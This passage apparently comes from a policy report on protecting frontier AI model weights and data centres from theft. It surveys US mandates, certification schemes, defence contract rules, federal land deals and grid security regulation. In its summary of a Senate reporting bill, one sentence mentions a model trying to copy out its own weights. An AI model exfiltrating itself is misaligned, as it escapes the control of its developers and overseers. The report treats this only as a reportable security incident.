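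Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for a mandate, because no American law can make Chinese developers slow down to secure their own models. Supporters can answer that those rivals have the most to gain from stealing American models, so security protects the American lead. But a mandate protects that lead only if the theft it prevents would have shrunk the lead more than the delay it causes.

If stealing a model would save a foreign developer a year of work, an upgrade that lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points preserves about 18 days of the American lead on average. On this measure, the upgrade is worthwhile if it delays American developers by a week, but not if it delays them by three months. Protections that hardly affect researchers' daily work, such as guards and better doors, pass this test easily, but isolated networks may not.

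A strict rule could also push new sites abroad. AI companies were already looking to the Gulf for cheap energy and investment when IFP wrote its series. IFP expected theft to be more likely, and more likely to succeed, outside the United States. If a mandate covered only domestic sites, a company could avoid it by building in a place where its models would be easier to steal.

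## Voluntary guidance, certification and critical infrastructure status

A voluntary scheme will not drive companies abroad, because any that dislike it can ignore it. But without a penalty for doing so, companies need some other reason to comply.

### What would make a firm comply

Customers have the most influence where the operator and the AI developer are separate companies. A developer can refuse to rent from an operator that lacks a particular certificate, as many companies already do with SOC 2 reports. But space is scarce, and a developer that needs chips urgently may accept weaker physical security. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026.

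Insurers can require security measures before they sell a policy, and can go to court if the customer lied about having them. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer that had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void it. But an insurer has a financial incentive to reduce only the losses it covers. In the worked example above, a $200 million upgrade reduced the operator's own expected loss by $100 million. An insurer covering that whole loss could cut its premiums by about $100 million, leaving the operator to pay the other $100 million. The harm to hospitals and banks would affect the premium only if they could sue the operator and the policy covered such claims.

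Investor pressure and concern for reputation are similarly limited as incentives for security. Shareholders care about losses to their own company rather than losses to others, and a theft that nobody notices doesn't harm the company's reputation.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government give AI developers more access to its intelligence, penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and staff-vetting programmes. Firms cannot buy this help elsewhere, and it is most useful against foreign states, where commercial incentives for security are weakest.

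### Executive Order 14409 and information-sharing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

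The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Data centres could benefit as much as anyone. But the model tests measure the damage a model could do to other people's computers, not how easily a thief could copy the model from the computers that store it.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which addresses data centre security more directly. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing the sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Research Service, which advises Congress, thinks this could include joint testing and technical support. That would fill a gap, because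 the NSA could test a site in ways that hired hackers cannot.

Participation in the model tests is hard to judge from outside. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, officials met several leading AI companies to discuss the new framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements afterwards and kept the testing standards classified.

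The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Developers may have a stronger reason to cooperate than the order provides. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had to switch off its model Fable 5 after release because of new Commerce Department export controls. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, but developers might still volunteer for early testing to avoid another surprise. Owners of poorly guarded data centres have had no comparable experience to motivate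 them.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed making government access to AI models before release compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that his bill would give the NSA at least 21 days with a model before release and fine developers at least $100,000 a day for refusing. Developers would still not have to follow the NSA's advice.

From 2006, companies and agencies discussed threats in confidence under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed it in March 2025. Several industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

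CISA announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on 30 June 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). Its sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security but cannot give orders to companies.

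ANCHOR-CI's charter omits the CIPAC liability protections that let executives discuss incidents in a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Industry valued those protections more than any other part of the old council. If Congress also lets the 2015 information-sharing law expire on 11 December, operators' lawyers will have good reason to recommend saying as little as possible.

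### How a private standard can bind

A shop that takes Visa or Mastercard has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), although no federal law requires it to. The standard dates from 2004, and a council founded by the big card companies maintains it. Its 12 requirements include encrypting card data sent over public networks and regularly testing security.

The standard is enforced through a chain of contracts. The card companies require compliance from the banks that process card payments, and those banks require it from their merchants. If a merchant falls short, the card company can fine the bank, which can recover the money from the merchant. A merchant that still refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

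Certification did not always prevent breaches. Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, had passed its assessment before hackers stole the details of more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies only after the breach came to light.

The card companies had good reason to build this system, because when thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards pay for much of the fraud and for the replacement cards. Those banks belong to the card networks, so the contracts connect the shop to many of the theft's victims. No such contracts connect an AI data centre to a hospital attacked with a stolen model.

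An AI version would also need a company that operators cannot do without. Developers could require certification at the sites they rent, but nobody could require it at a site where Google owns the building, designs the chips and trains the model. NVIDIA could refuse to sell accelerators to uncertified sites, but it would be turning away customers to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

### An industry certifier for AI

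Mitch and colleagues describe a certification body that would have no company like Visa to enforce its standards. A developer would register its model with a "Frontier AI Security Standards Organization" and assess its own security. An outside auditor would check the assessment, a committee would review the audit, and the organisation would list the developer in a public registry. Members would have to report incidents and undergo regular vulnerability scans. The organisation could suspend or decertify members that broke the rules and publish their violations.

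Joining would be voluntary, but the rules would bind anyone who joined. RAND expects voluntary membership to keep the standards fairly lenient, since strict ones would deter developers. But developers may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them, and they know which measures would work in practice. The developer would hold the certificate, so an audit of a rented data centre would be of little use unless it also covered the developer's landlords and operators.

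### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American securities brokers. It is less voluntary than the term "self-regulator" suggests. In the model Thomas describes, membership is mandatory, the rules have the force of law, and a government agency can direct or veto what the private body does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

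Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's help, for a body under the SEC. Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear what the body would test or who would fund it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had since run into trouble.

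These proposals are mainly about models. Under Google's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A regulator of this kind could add data centre security to its rules. But Thomas's design covers developers of very large models, so a company that only operates buildings would not be a member and would have no vote. It might still have to help pay for the regulator, because Thomas would fund it through a charge on companies that provide computing, which would pass the cost on to their customers.

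An executive order could not create the whole system. Thomas thinks legislation is essential to compel membership, make the rules binding and exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation, identifies antitrust as the main constraint. If leading developers agreed to boycott uncertified data centres, a small operator could accuse them of conspiring to shut it out.

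Industry might also capture its own regulator. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors to 10 from industry, and let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the board fails to. But he thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances for this job, and would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

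### What critical infrastructure status does in law

Making AI data centres a critical infrastructure sector would by itself impose few or no duties. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The largest AI data centres could plausibly meet that definition today, but they are not a separate sector on the government's list of 16, which the president can change. The current list is in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024.

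A new sector would get a lead agency (a sector risk management agency) to coordinate with its companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes these arrangements as voluntary partnerships. Designation also gives companies access to federal services, often free, including help after an attack, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

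As a presidential memorandum, NSM-22 can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but new powers over private companies have to come from Congress. The high-voltage grid, for example, has binding security rules because a separate statute provides for them. The American Security Project therefore overstates the memorandum's effect when it writes that NSM-22 gives lead agencies the authority to set minimum security requirements.

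Incident reporting is the closest thing to an automatic duty for critical infrastructure companies. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), requires CISA to make certain infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The draft rule of April 2024 would cover companies in any critical infrastructure sector that exceed a size threshold, and some that meet sector-specific criteria. Large cloud companies might therefore have to report under the rule as part of the information technology sector.

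A new sector would let CISA write criteria for AI data centres, which could cover, for instance, a small operator whose tenant is a leading developer. But CISA would have to finish the rule first. DHS announced more public meetings about the draft in February 2026, and the American Security Project still called the requirements "forthcoming" in June.

### Two proposals for a new sector

In June 2026 the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The sector would include only the largest sites, those with more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, which is the threshold in Trump's 2025 order on data centre permits. CISA and NIST would publish minimum cybersecurity standards that varied with a site's size and the sensitivity of its work. The agencies responsible for water, energy and communications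 would map how data centres depend on those systems and run joint simulated attacks.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed a much wider sector that would include AI models, their weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that deliver AI to users. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the group's report, told CyberScoop that CISA should lead because it already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across the government.

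The wider version has the advantage that a developer renting its computing would belong to the same sector as the data centre it uses. But it would overlap with existing sectors and bring in companies with little in common. The government has had trouble with long lists before. According to the Congressional Research Service, a DHS database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks.

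The administration does not appear to have taken a public position on either proposal, but its other decisions suggest it does not favour them. It has tried to shift responsibility for infrastructure risks to the states and proposed budgets that would shrink the existing partnerships. It gave the Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse, and its memorandum on data centre security assigns the work to defence, energy and intelligence officials. Cybersecurity Dive reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) that CISA was also absent from public discussions of the new task force. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that naming a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

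CISA may not have much to offer a new sector. It has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and scaled back its help for infrastructure operators (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). If AI data centres also sought its help, some of the richest companies in the world would compete for free services with small water utilities that cannot afford their own security teams. CISA could reserve these services for smaller operators and offer the large ones mainly intelligence, which they cannot buy.

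### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Voluntary guidance can become close to a rule in negligence cases, because courts can use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. No law required the radios, and most tug companies did not supply them. If NIST finalises SP 800-239, a court could similarly use it as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit over a data centre breach, even if most operators had ignored it.

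Regulators use guidance in much the same way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers repeatedly stole its customers' data, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of the security standard it had to meet. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, partly because the FTC had published a guide to good data security years earlier. The FTC can also act against a company that falsely advertises compliance with a standard, so a public promise to follow a voluntary standard can carry legal risk.

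Legislators sometimes write a voluntary standard into law. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with PCI DSS. Ohio instead gives companies that follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's, a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on which workers were essential during the pandemic. It meant them to be advisory, but some states wrote them into their closure orders, which gave them legal force there, according to the Congressional Research Service.

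Contracts can make voluntary guidance binding sooner because nobody has to wait for a security breach or a new law. If a lease requires the operator to follow "current NIST guidance", the tenant can sue if the operator does not. Such a clause could also bind the operator to future versions it has not seen, so a cautious operator would name a particular edition or insist on renegotiating the price when the guidance changes.

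Lawsuits are a weak defence against the theft of model weights. A hospital attacked with a stolen model would have to discover the theft, trace it to a particular data centre and persuade a court that the operator owed the hospital a duty of care. The data centre's tenant could sue more easily, but only for its own losses.

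## Security as a condition of federal contracts, land and permits

The federal government, unlike a hospital attacked with a stolen AI model, often has an agreement with a data centre's operator or something to offer in return for one. It can make security a condition of a contract, site, permit or loan, and withhold payment or end the agreement if the operator does not comply.

The amount of security the government can get this way depends on how much its offer is worth to the operator. In the worked example above, the operator had a net loss of $100 million from buying a $200 million upgrade. It would therefore accept the upgrade as a condition of any federal offer worth more than $100 million, and turn down anything smaller.

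### What Section 1513 requires

Congress has already ordered security conditions for the Pentagon's AI suppliers in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) that became law on 18 December 2025.

The section applies to any company that has a contract or other agreement with the Department of Defense to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system that the department acquires. Because it covers hosting, it includes data centre operators as well as AI developers. But an operator that deals only with the developer has no agreement with the department, so the duties would apply to it only if the rules made contractors pass them on to their suppliers, as defence contracts often do.

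The companies would have to protect the model weights, source code, training data, the methods behind the system and the software that tests it. This requirement could reach well beyond military sites. If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, its commercial data centres also hold copies of the weights the Pentagon bought. The Pentagon could require the developer to protect every copy or only the one on military networks, though protecting only that one would do little good if a thief could take the weights from a commercial site. Congress told the Pentagon to tailor the rules narrowly to the technology and the task, and contractors' lawyers will cite that to argue for the narrower requirement.

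The Secretary of Defense must first write a framework of cyber and physical security practices. It must cover insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The framework would fill several gaps in NIST's draft.

The framework must also match protection to the harm that theft or tampering could do, and give priority to the most capable models. The strictest requirements for those models must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified work. Congress did not mention RAND's scale, but requirements that strict would presumably have to be set at SL4 or above.

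Because the framework alone would not bind contractors, the Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for Pentagon contracts, or take similar action. Congress wants the framework to draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes the data centre draft, and to extend the Pentagon's existing schemes, including CMMC, its certification for contractors.

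Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security requirements against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. It gave no formula for comparing a month's delay with a lower chance of theft, so different Secretaries could use the clause to either reject or justify isolated networks.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The Pentagon only had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon was still working on the framework after NIST published its draft in July 2026.

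The same act also ordered a security policy for the Pentagon's own AI systems and NSA guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA knows those attackers better than NIST does, so its guidance would be a natural source for the strictest contract terms. Companies could ignore the guidance until the Pentagon puts it into contracts.

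### How earlier contract rules fared

The Pentagon created CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, because it could not rely on contractors' assessments of their own security. From the end of 2017, the Pentagon's procurement rules (DFARS) required companies that held sensitive but unclassified military information to follow the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. The companies assessed their own compliance. In January 2021 one of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year an outside consultant put the score at −142. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the resulting Justice Department case.

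One company's score doesn't show how common such errors were, but the Pentagon's inspector general had already found in a 2019 audit that a group of contractors did not consistently use strong passwords or multi-factor authentication.

CMMC adds outside checks for the more sensitive work. Companies at Level 1 still assess themselves, but many at Level 2 need an accredited assessor. Level 3 adds protections against state-backed hackers, and government assessors examine companies at that level. Once the Pentagon writes a level into a contract, only companies that have reached it can win the work.

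The scheme began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finished it in the autumn of 2025. Crowell writes that many contractors were still unprepared. If the AI rules took as long, they would start to apply in late 2031. They could come sooner because the Pentagon would be adding to a working scheme that already has assessors and contract clauses, but the assessors would have to learn to inspect training clusters.

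FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, applies to cloud services. An independent assessor checks a service against a set of controls from SP 800-53, and an agency decides whether to authorise it. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment. More sensitive data requires more controls, and the "High" baseline is the strictest.

The White House created FedRAMP in 2011, but agencies often ignored it before Congress put it into law in 2022. GAO found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP, and that together those 15 were using 247 cloud services that had not gone through it. The Pentagon might similarly buy an AI model it urgently wants from a developer that has not met the security terms.

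Big cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also limit FedRAMP's effect on their other sites by running separate cloud regions for government customers, where they can apply stricter rules. This works well for an agency's tax records, which can stay in the government region, but not for model weights if the same model also serves other customers from an ordinary data centre.

The toughest conditions apply to companies that handle classified information, under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993. A company needs a facility clearance before it can see classified material, and an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it because it cannot apply on its own. Its senior managers need personal clearances, and it has to limit any foreign control. It must also report suspicious contacts to the government and run a programme to detect insider threats.

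These rules cover staff, buildings and ownership, so they could supply much of what the NIST draft lacks. But they protect only what the government has classified, which does not normally include the weights of a commercial model. A developer could do its Pentagon work in a cleared room and keep the original weights somewhere far less secure. Enforcement has also been patchy. GAO reported in 2018 that the Pentagon agency in charge was unable to review about 60% of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016.

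### Bills on reporting theft to the Pentagon

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a narrower condition on 2 June 2026. Her bill, S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would add an incident-reporting clause to Pentagon AI contracts. A company that supplies a frontier model would have 72 hours to report an actual or attempted theft of model weights, an attempted intrusion by a foreign adversary, a compromised supplier, or tampering with training data or checkpoints. Attempted theft would include a model trying to copy out its own weights. The company would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by the model.

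The Pentagon would have to include the clause in new contracts and add it to existing ones within 90 days. The clause would not require any particular defence. The bill places the duty to report on companies that develop or provide models, so companies that only host them would be exempt. A developer would have to report a break-in at a building it rents, but might never learn of the break-in unless its lease required the operator to disclose it.

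In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed another bill, which would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that these companies would have to describe their security measures, disclose who has access to the model weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. A company that certified something false could face a case like MORSECORP's. The bill's security guidance would remain voluntary.

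Proposals like these often become law through the annual defence act. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the fiscal 2027 act. Both chambers published versions that day, but differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for software that automatically monitors data security in AI systems. Gillibrand's reporting clause can bind contractors only if Congress enacts it, in this act or separately.

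### Special Compute Zones

Electricity may give the government more influence over AI companies than contracts do. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the government would help companies build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time.

Special compute zones could be on federal land, near nuclear plants or at coal plants due to close. Companies would get faster environmental reviews and help financing new power plants. The president would also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put national defence orders ahead of others, to give priority to their orders for turbines and transformers. Tim Fist of IFP argues in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that concentrating on a few places would mean fewer parties have to coordinate.

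In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centres would have to invest enough in security to defend against the most sophisticated attackers. This requirement would be broader than Section 1513 because it would cover the landlord, the operator and the AI developer, whether or not each had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

IFP names several existing standards that the companies should meet:

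- CMMC Level 3
- FedRAMP High
- the "Optimal" level of CISA's zero trust model, which includes automated monitoring and gives users access only to what a task requires
- NIST's SP 800-171 for sensitive unclassified information
- NIST's FIPS 140-3 for hardware that processes and protects sensitive data
- NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, with its supplement for AI

IFP calls these standards only a useful baseline, and FAI likewise found that general standards miss much of what is unusual about AI training. The government would address some of what the standards miss by helping to design the sites, vetting staff, tracking equipment shipments and having its own hackers test the defences. NIST would also look for gaps in its hardware standards.

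Cheap electricity alone probably would not make the offer attractive enough. Using 2024 prices, IFP estimates that a data centre with NVIDIA H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build and equip, or $11,250 a year spread over four years. The power for each chip cost only $552 a year. At a hypothetical site with 100,000 of these chips, halving the power bill would save about $28 million a year.

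Faster access to power is worth much more. If the same site were finished but had no electricity, it would lose about $94 million of its value every month as the chips aged. Getting power five weeks sooner would therefore be worth more than $100 million, enough to persuade the operator in the worked example to buy the upgrade. But the government would have to deliver on time, because a company that installed expensive defences and then waited years for a promised power plant would have done better elsewhere.

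The government has attached security conditions to infrastructure money before. Companies that received Smart Grid Investment Grants under a 2009 programme had to carry out cybersecurity plans. Chipmakers that applied for money under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and to promise not to expand certain advanced production in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can take money back from chipmakers that break their terms. Such a power is valuable because it lasts after construction, when a company already has its permits and has less reason to cooperate. (Federal loans and grants are also a subsidy, whatever conditions come with them.)

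### Federal land under Biden and Trump

In his last week in office, President Biden issued Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which told the Defense and Energy Departments to find land they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. Bidders were to submit a security plan that included controls on staff and access to materials, and the departments would consider security when choosing the winners.

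The leases would then require the companies to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards in consultation with defence, energy and intelligence officials. The requirement covered model weights that a company developed, used or stored at the site. Read literally, it could have applied to any other data centre that held a copy of a model trained on federal land. That would have closed the gap left by separate government regions.

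IFP thought these requirements were a good start but too weak to stop sophisticated adversaries. It also criticised the order for insisting on clean energy and for lacking a full plan to speed up permits. The terms were never properly tested, because President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before Biden's target date of 1 January 2026 for starting construction.

Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14318 or *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers companies more and asks less of them:

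| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy Department sites | Defense, Energy and Interior Department sites |
| Money | Companies bear all costs, including fair rent | Possible loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security standard | Cyber, supply-chain and physical standards that NIST identifies | None named |
| Testing of models | Companies agree to government evaluations | No requirement |
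| Investors | Companies report them and exclude any that the departments consider a security risk | No requirement |

Under Trump's order, some projects on federal land could skip environmental impact statements, which have traditionally taken 18 to 36 months, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). But part of this benefit just offsets a burden that comes with building on federal land. IFP says that energy projects there automatically need a federal environmental review, while a company that builds on private land without federal money may not need one.

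Trump's order comes closest to a security condition in its wording on military bases, where leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe. A commander could satisfy it by checking that the data centre's staff posed no danger to the base, without checking who could copy the model weights.

Trump removed Biden's instruction to include security terms, but agencies still have the power to include them. The Energy Department and the military can negotiate strict terms as landlords. In April 2025 the Energy Department asked the industry for ideas on using the department's land, and it made a further announcement alongside Trump's order, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, all with a long history of nuclear work.

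FAI's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) argued that data centres on federal land need stricter security than conventional ones because of the sensitive work they may do. Trump's order leaves security requirements to each agency and lease, so a company on an Air Force base could have different duties from one at a nuclear site. Agencies that compete for tenants may also hesitate to ask for much. Congress did not set a minimum in the fiscal 2026 defence act either. The Congressional Research Service describes the act's provision on data centres at military bases as dealing with energy and usage requirements.

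The order could discourage strict security terms in federal loans and grants. A project can avoid a federal environmental review if the agency funding it lacks substantial control over how it uses the money, and the order presumes the agency lacks that control when the aid is less than half of the project's cost. Local opponents of a data centre might argue that detailed security terms gave the agency such control, so an agency that wanted to avoid a dispute would have a reason to keep its terms light. Courts might well reject the argument, since requiring a project to guard model weights is not much like controlling its construction budget.

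### Firms that decline and sites that need no permit

A company that dislikes the conditions can refuse the offer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned that some contractors might leave defence work if Congress restricted their share buybacks and dividends. The Chamber lobbies for business and had reason to make the threat sound serious, and its warning was not about security requirements. But AI companies could make the same threat more credibly than traditional arms makers, because most of their customers are civilians. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

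A leading developer can also lack a contract for reasons unrelated to security. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use its Claude models, Vincent reported. The Pentagon cannot use contract terms to improve security at a developer it refuses to contract with, even if that developer's models are among those a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal.

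Companies that already have good security are the most likely to accept these conditions, because operators with poor defences would have to spend more to qualify for the same contract or permit. The government could make the offer more generous to attract those operators, but it would then give well-defended companies more than they needed to accept.

Permits are of little use for securing existing data centres. Adding only shielding or a separate network to an old hall would not reach the 100-megawatt threshold for new load in Trump's order, and an operator that wants to change nothing has no reason to apply for a permit. The government's best chance comes when an operator expands a campus. It could then offer faster permits for the new halls on condition that the operator also upgrades the old ones, which may share staff and networks with them.

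Contracts can cover existing buildings more easily, because a customer can demand better security wherever its work is done. The Pentagon can also ask for more security at each contract renewal. But an operator can ignore all of these conditions without penalty if its data centre is already built on private land, it has no plans to expand, and it does no federal work there.

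## Mandatory security in electricity, nuclear power, chemicals and pipelines

A mandatory standard would bind even an operator that wants nothing from the government. The United States has tried such standards in four industries where a security failure can hurt people far outside the company.

| Industry | Who writes the rules | Ranking of sites | Main checks | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
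| High-voltage electricity | An industry body, subject to federal approval | Low, medium or high impact on the grid | Audits | Fines |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Type of facility and nuclear material | Inspections and mock attacks | Loss of licence |
| Chemicals (until July 2023) | Department of Homeland Security | Four risk tiers | Approval of security plans, then inspections | Orders to shut down |
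| Pipelines | Transportation Security Administration | Critical or not | Approval of security plans, then inspections | Fines |

### Electricity

The grid's security rules grew out of blackouts rather than attacks. In 1965 a blackout left more than 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada without electricity. The industry then set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write standards for keeping the power on. The standards were voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully comply. Because utilities share a network, one careless utility can cut off its neighbours' customers, so NERC asked Congress for the authority to enforce its standards.

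*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces draft bills for mandatory reliability standards back to 1998, but Congress acted only after August 2003, when overgrown trees and a broken alarm system in Ohio led to the worst blackout in American history. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the standards mandatory and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of them. In July 2006, FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write and enforce them. FERC approved NERC's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, in January 2008, according to its *Cyber and Grid Security*.

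It took only two and a half years to get from statute to security rules because much of the text already existed. NERC had turned its old policies into 90 measurable standards before the Act passed. It had also issued an urgent cybersecurity standard in 2003, according to Control Engineering's *What you need to know about the NERC CIP standards*. Even so, FERC ordered significant changes to the CIP standards on the day it approved them.

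FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order a new one, but it cannot write one itself. People who know the equipment do the drafting, which slows the process and may make the standards less strict. In September 2025 FERC gave NERC 18 months to propose a fix for gaps in the rules on suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). FERC must then approve the fix, and utilities will get more time to comply. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO review which found that the CIP standards did not fully cover the best practices of a leading standards organisation.

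The CIP standards sort computer systems by how badly their failure would affect the grid and set separate requirements for each category, as Breaking Energy explains. An attacker could get around this by targeting many low-impact sites at once. In March 2026, FERC approved a standard to reduce that risk in *Order No. 918*.

Physical security has a similar gap. In April 2013 gunmen shot out 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and the following year FERC approved a physical security standard. It covers only sites whose loss could destabilise the wider grid, so it does little for places like Moore County, North Carolina, where gunfire at two substations cut off about 45,000 customers in December 2022. In September 2026 FERC approved a new version, with tighter deadlines for assessing risks and clearer thresholds for which sites are covered, according to its *Summaries September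 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). Companies have until October 2028 to comply, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*.

Regional bodies under NERC audit the companies, and FERC runs some audits itself. NERC can impose fines with FERC's approval. In 2019 a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million, about four hours of revenue for a company of Duke's size, for 127 violations of the CIP standards.

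Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the standards work. FERC's staff publish a yearly report on compliance weaknesses, but they base it on non-public audits, according to Troutman Energy Report. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a major American blackout, though that might have been true without the standards too. Volt Typhoon's break-in at a small Massachusetts utility shows that hackers can also target local companies, which the high-voltage rules barely cover.

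### Nuclear power

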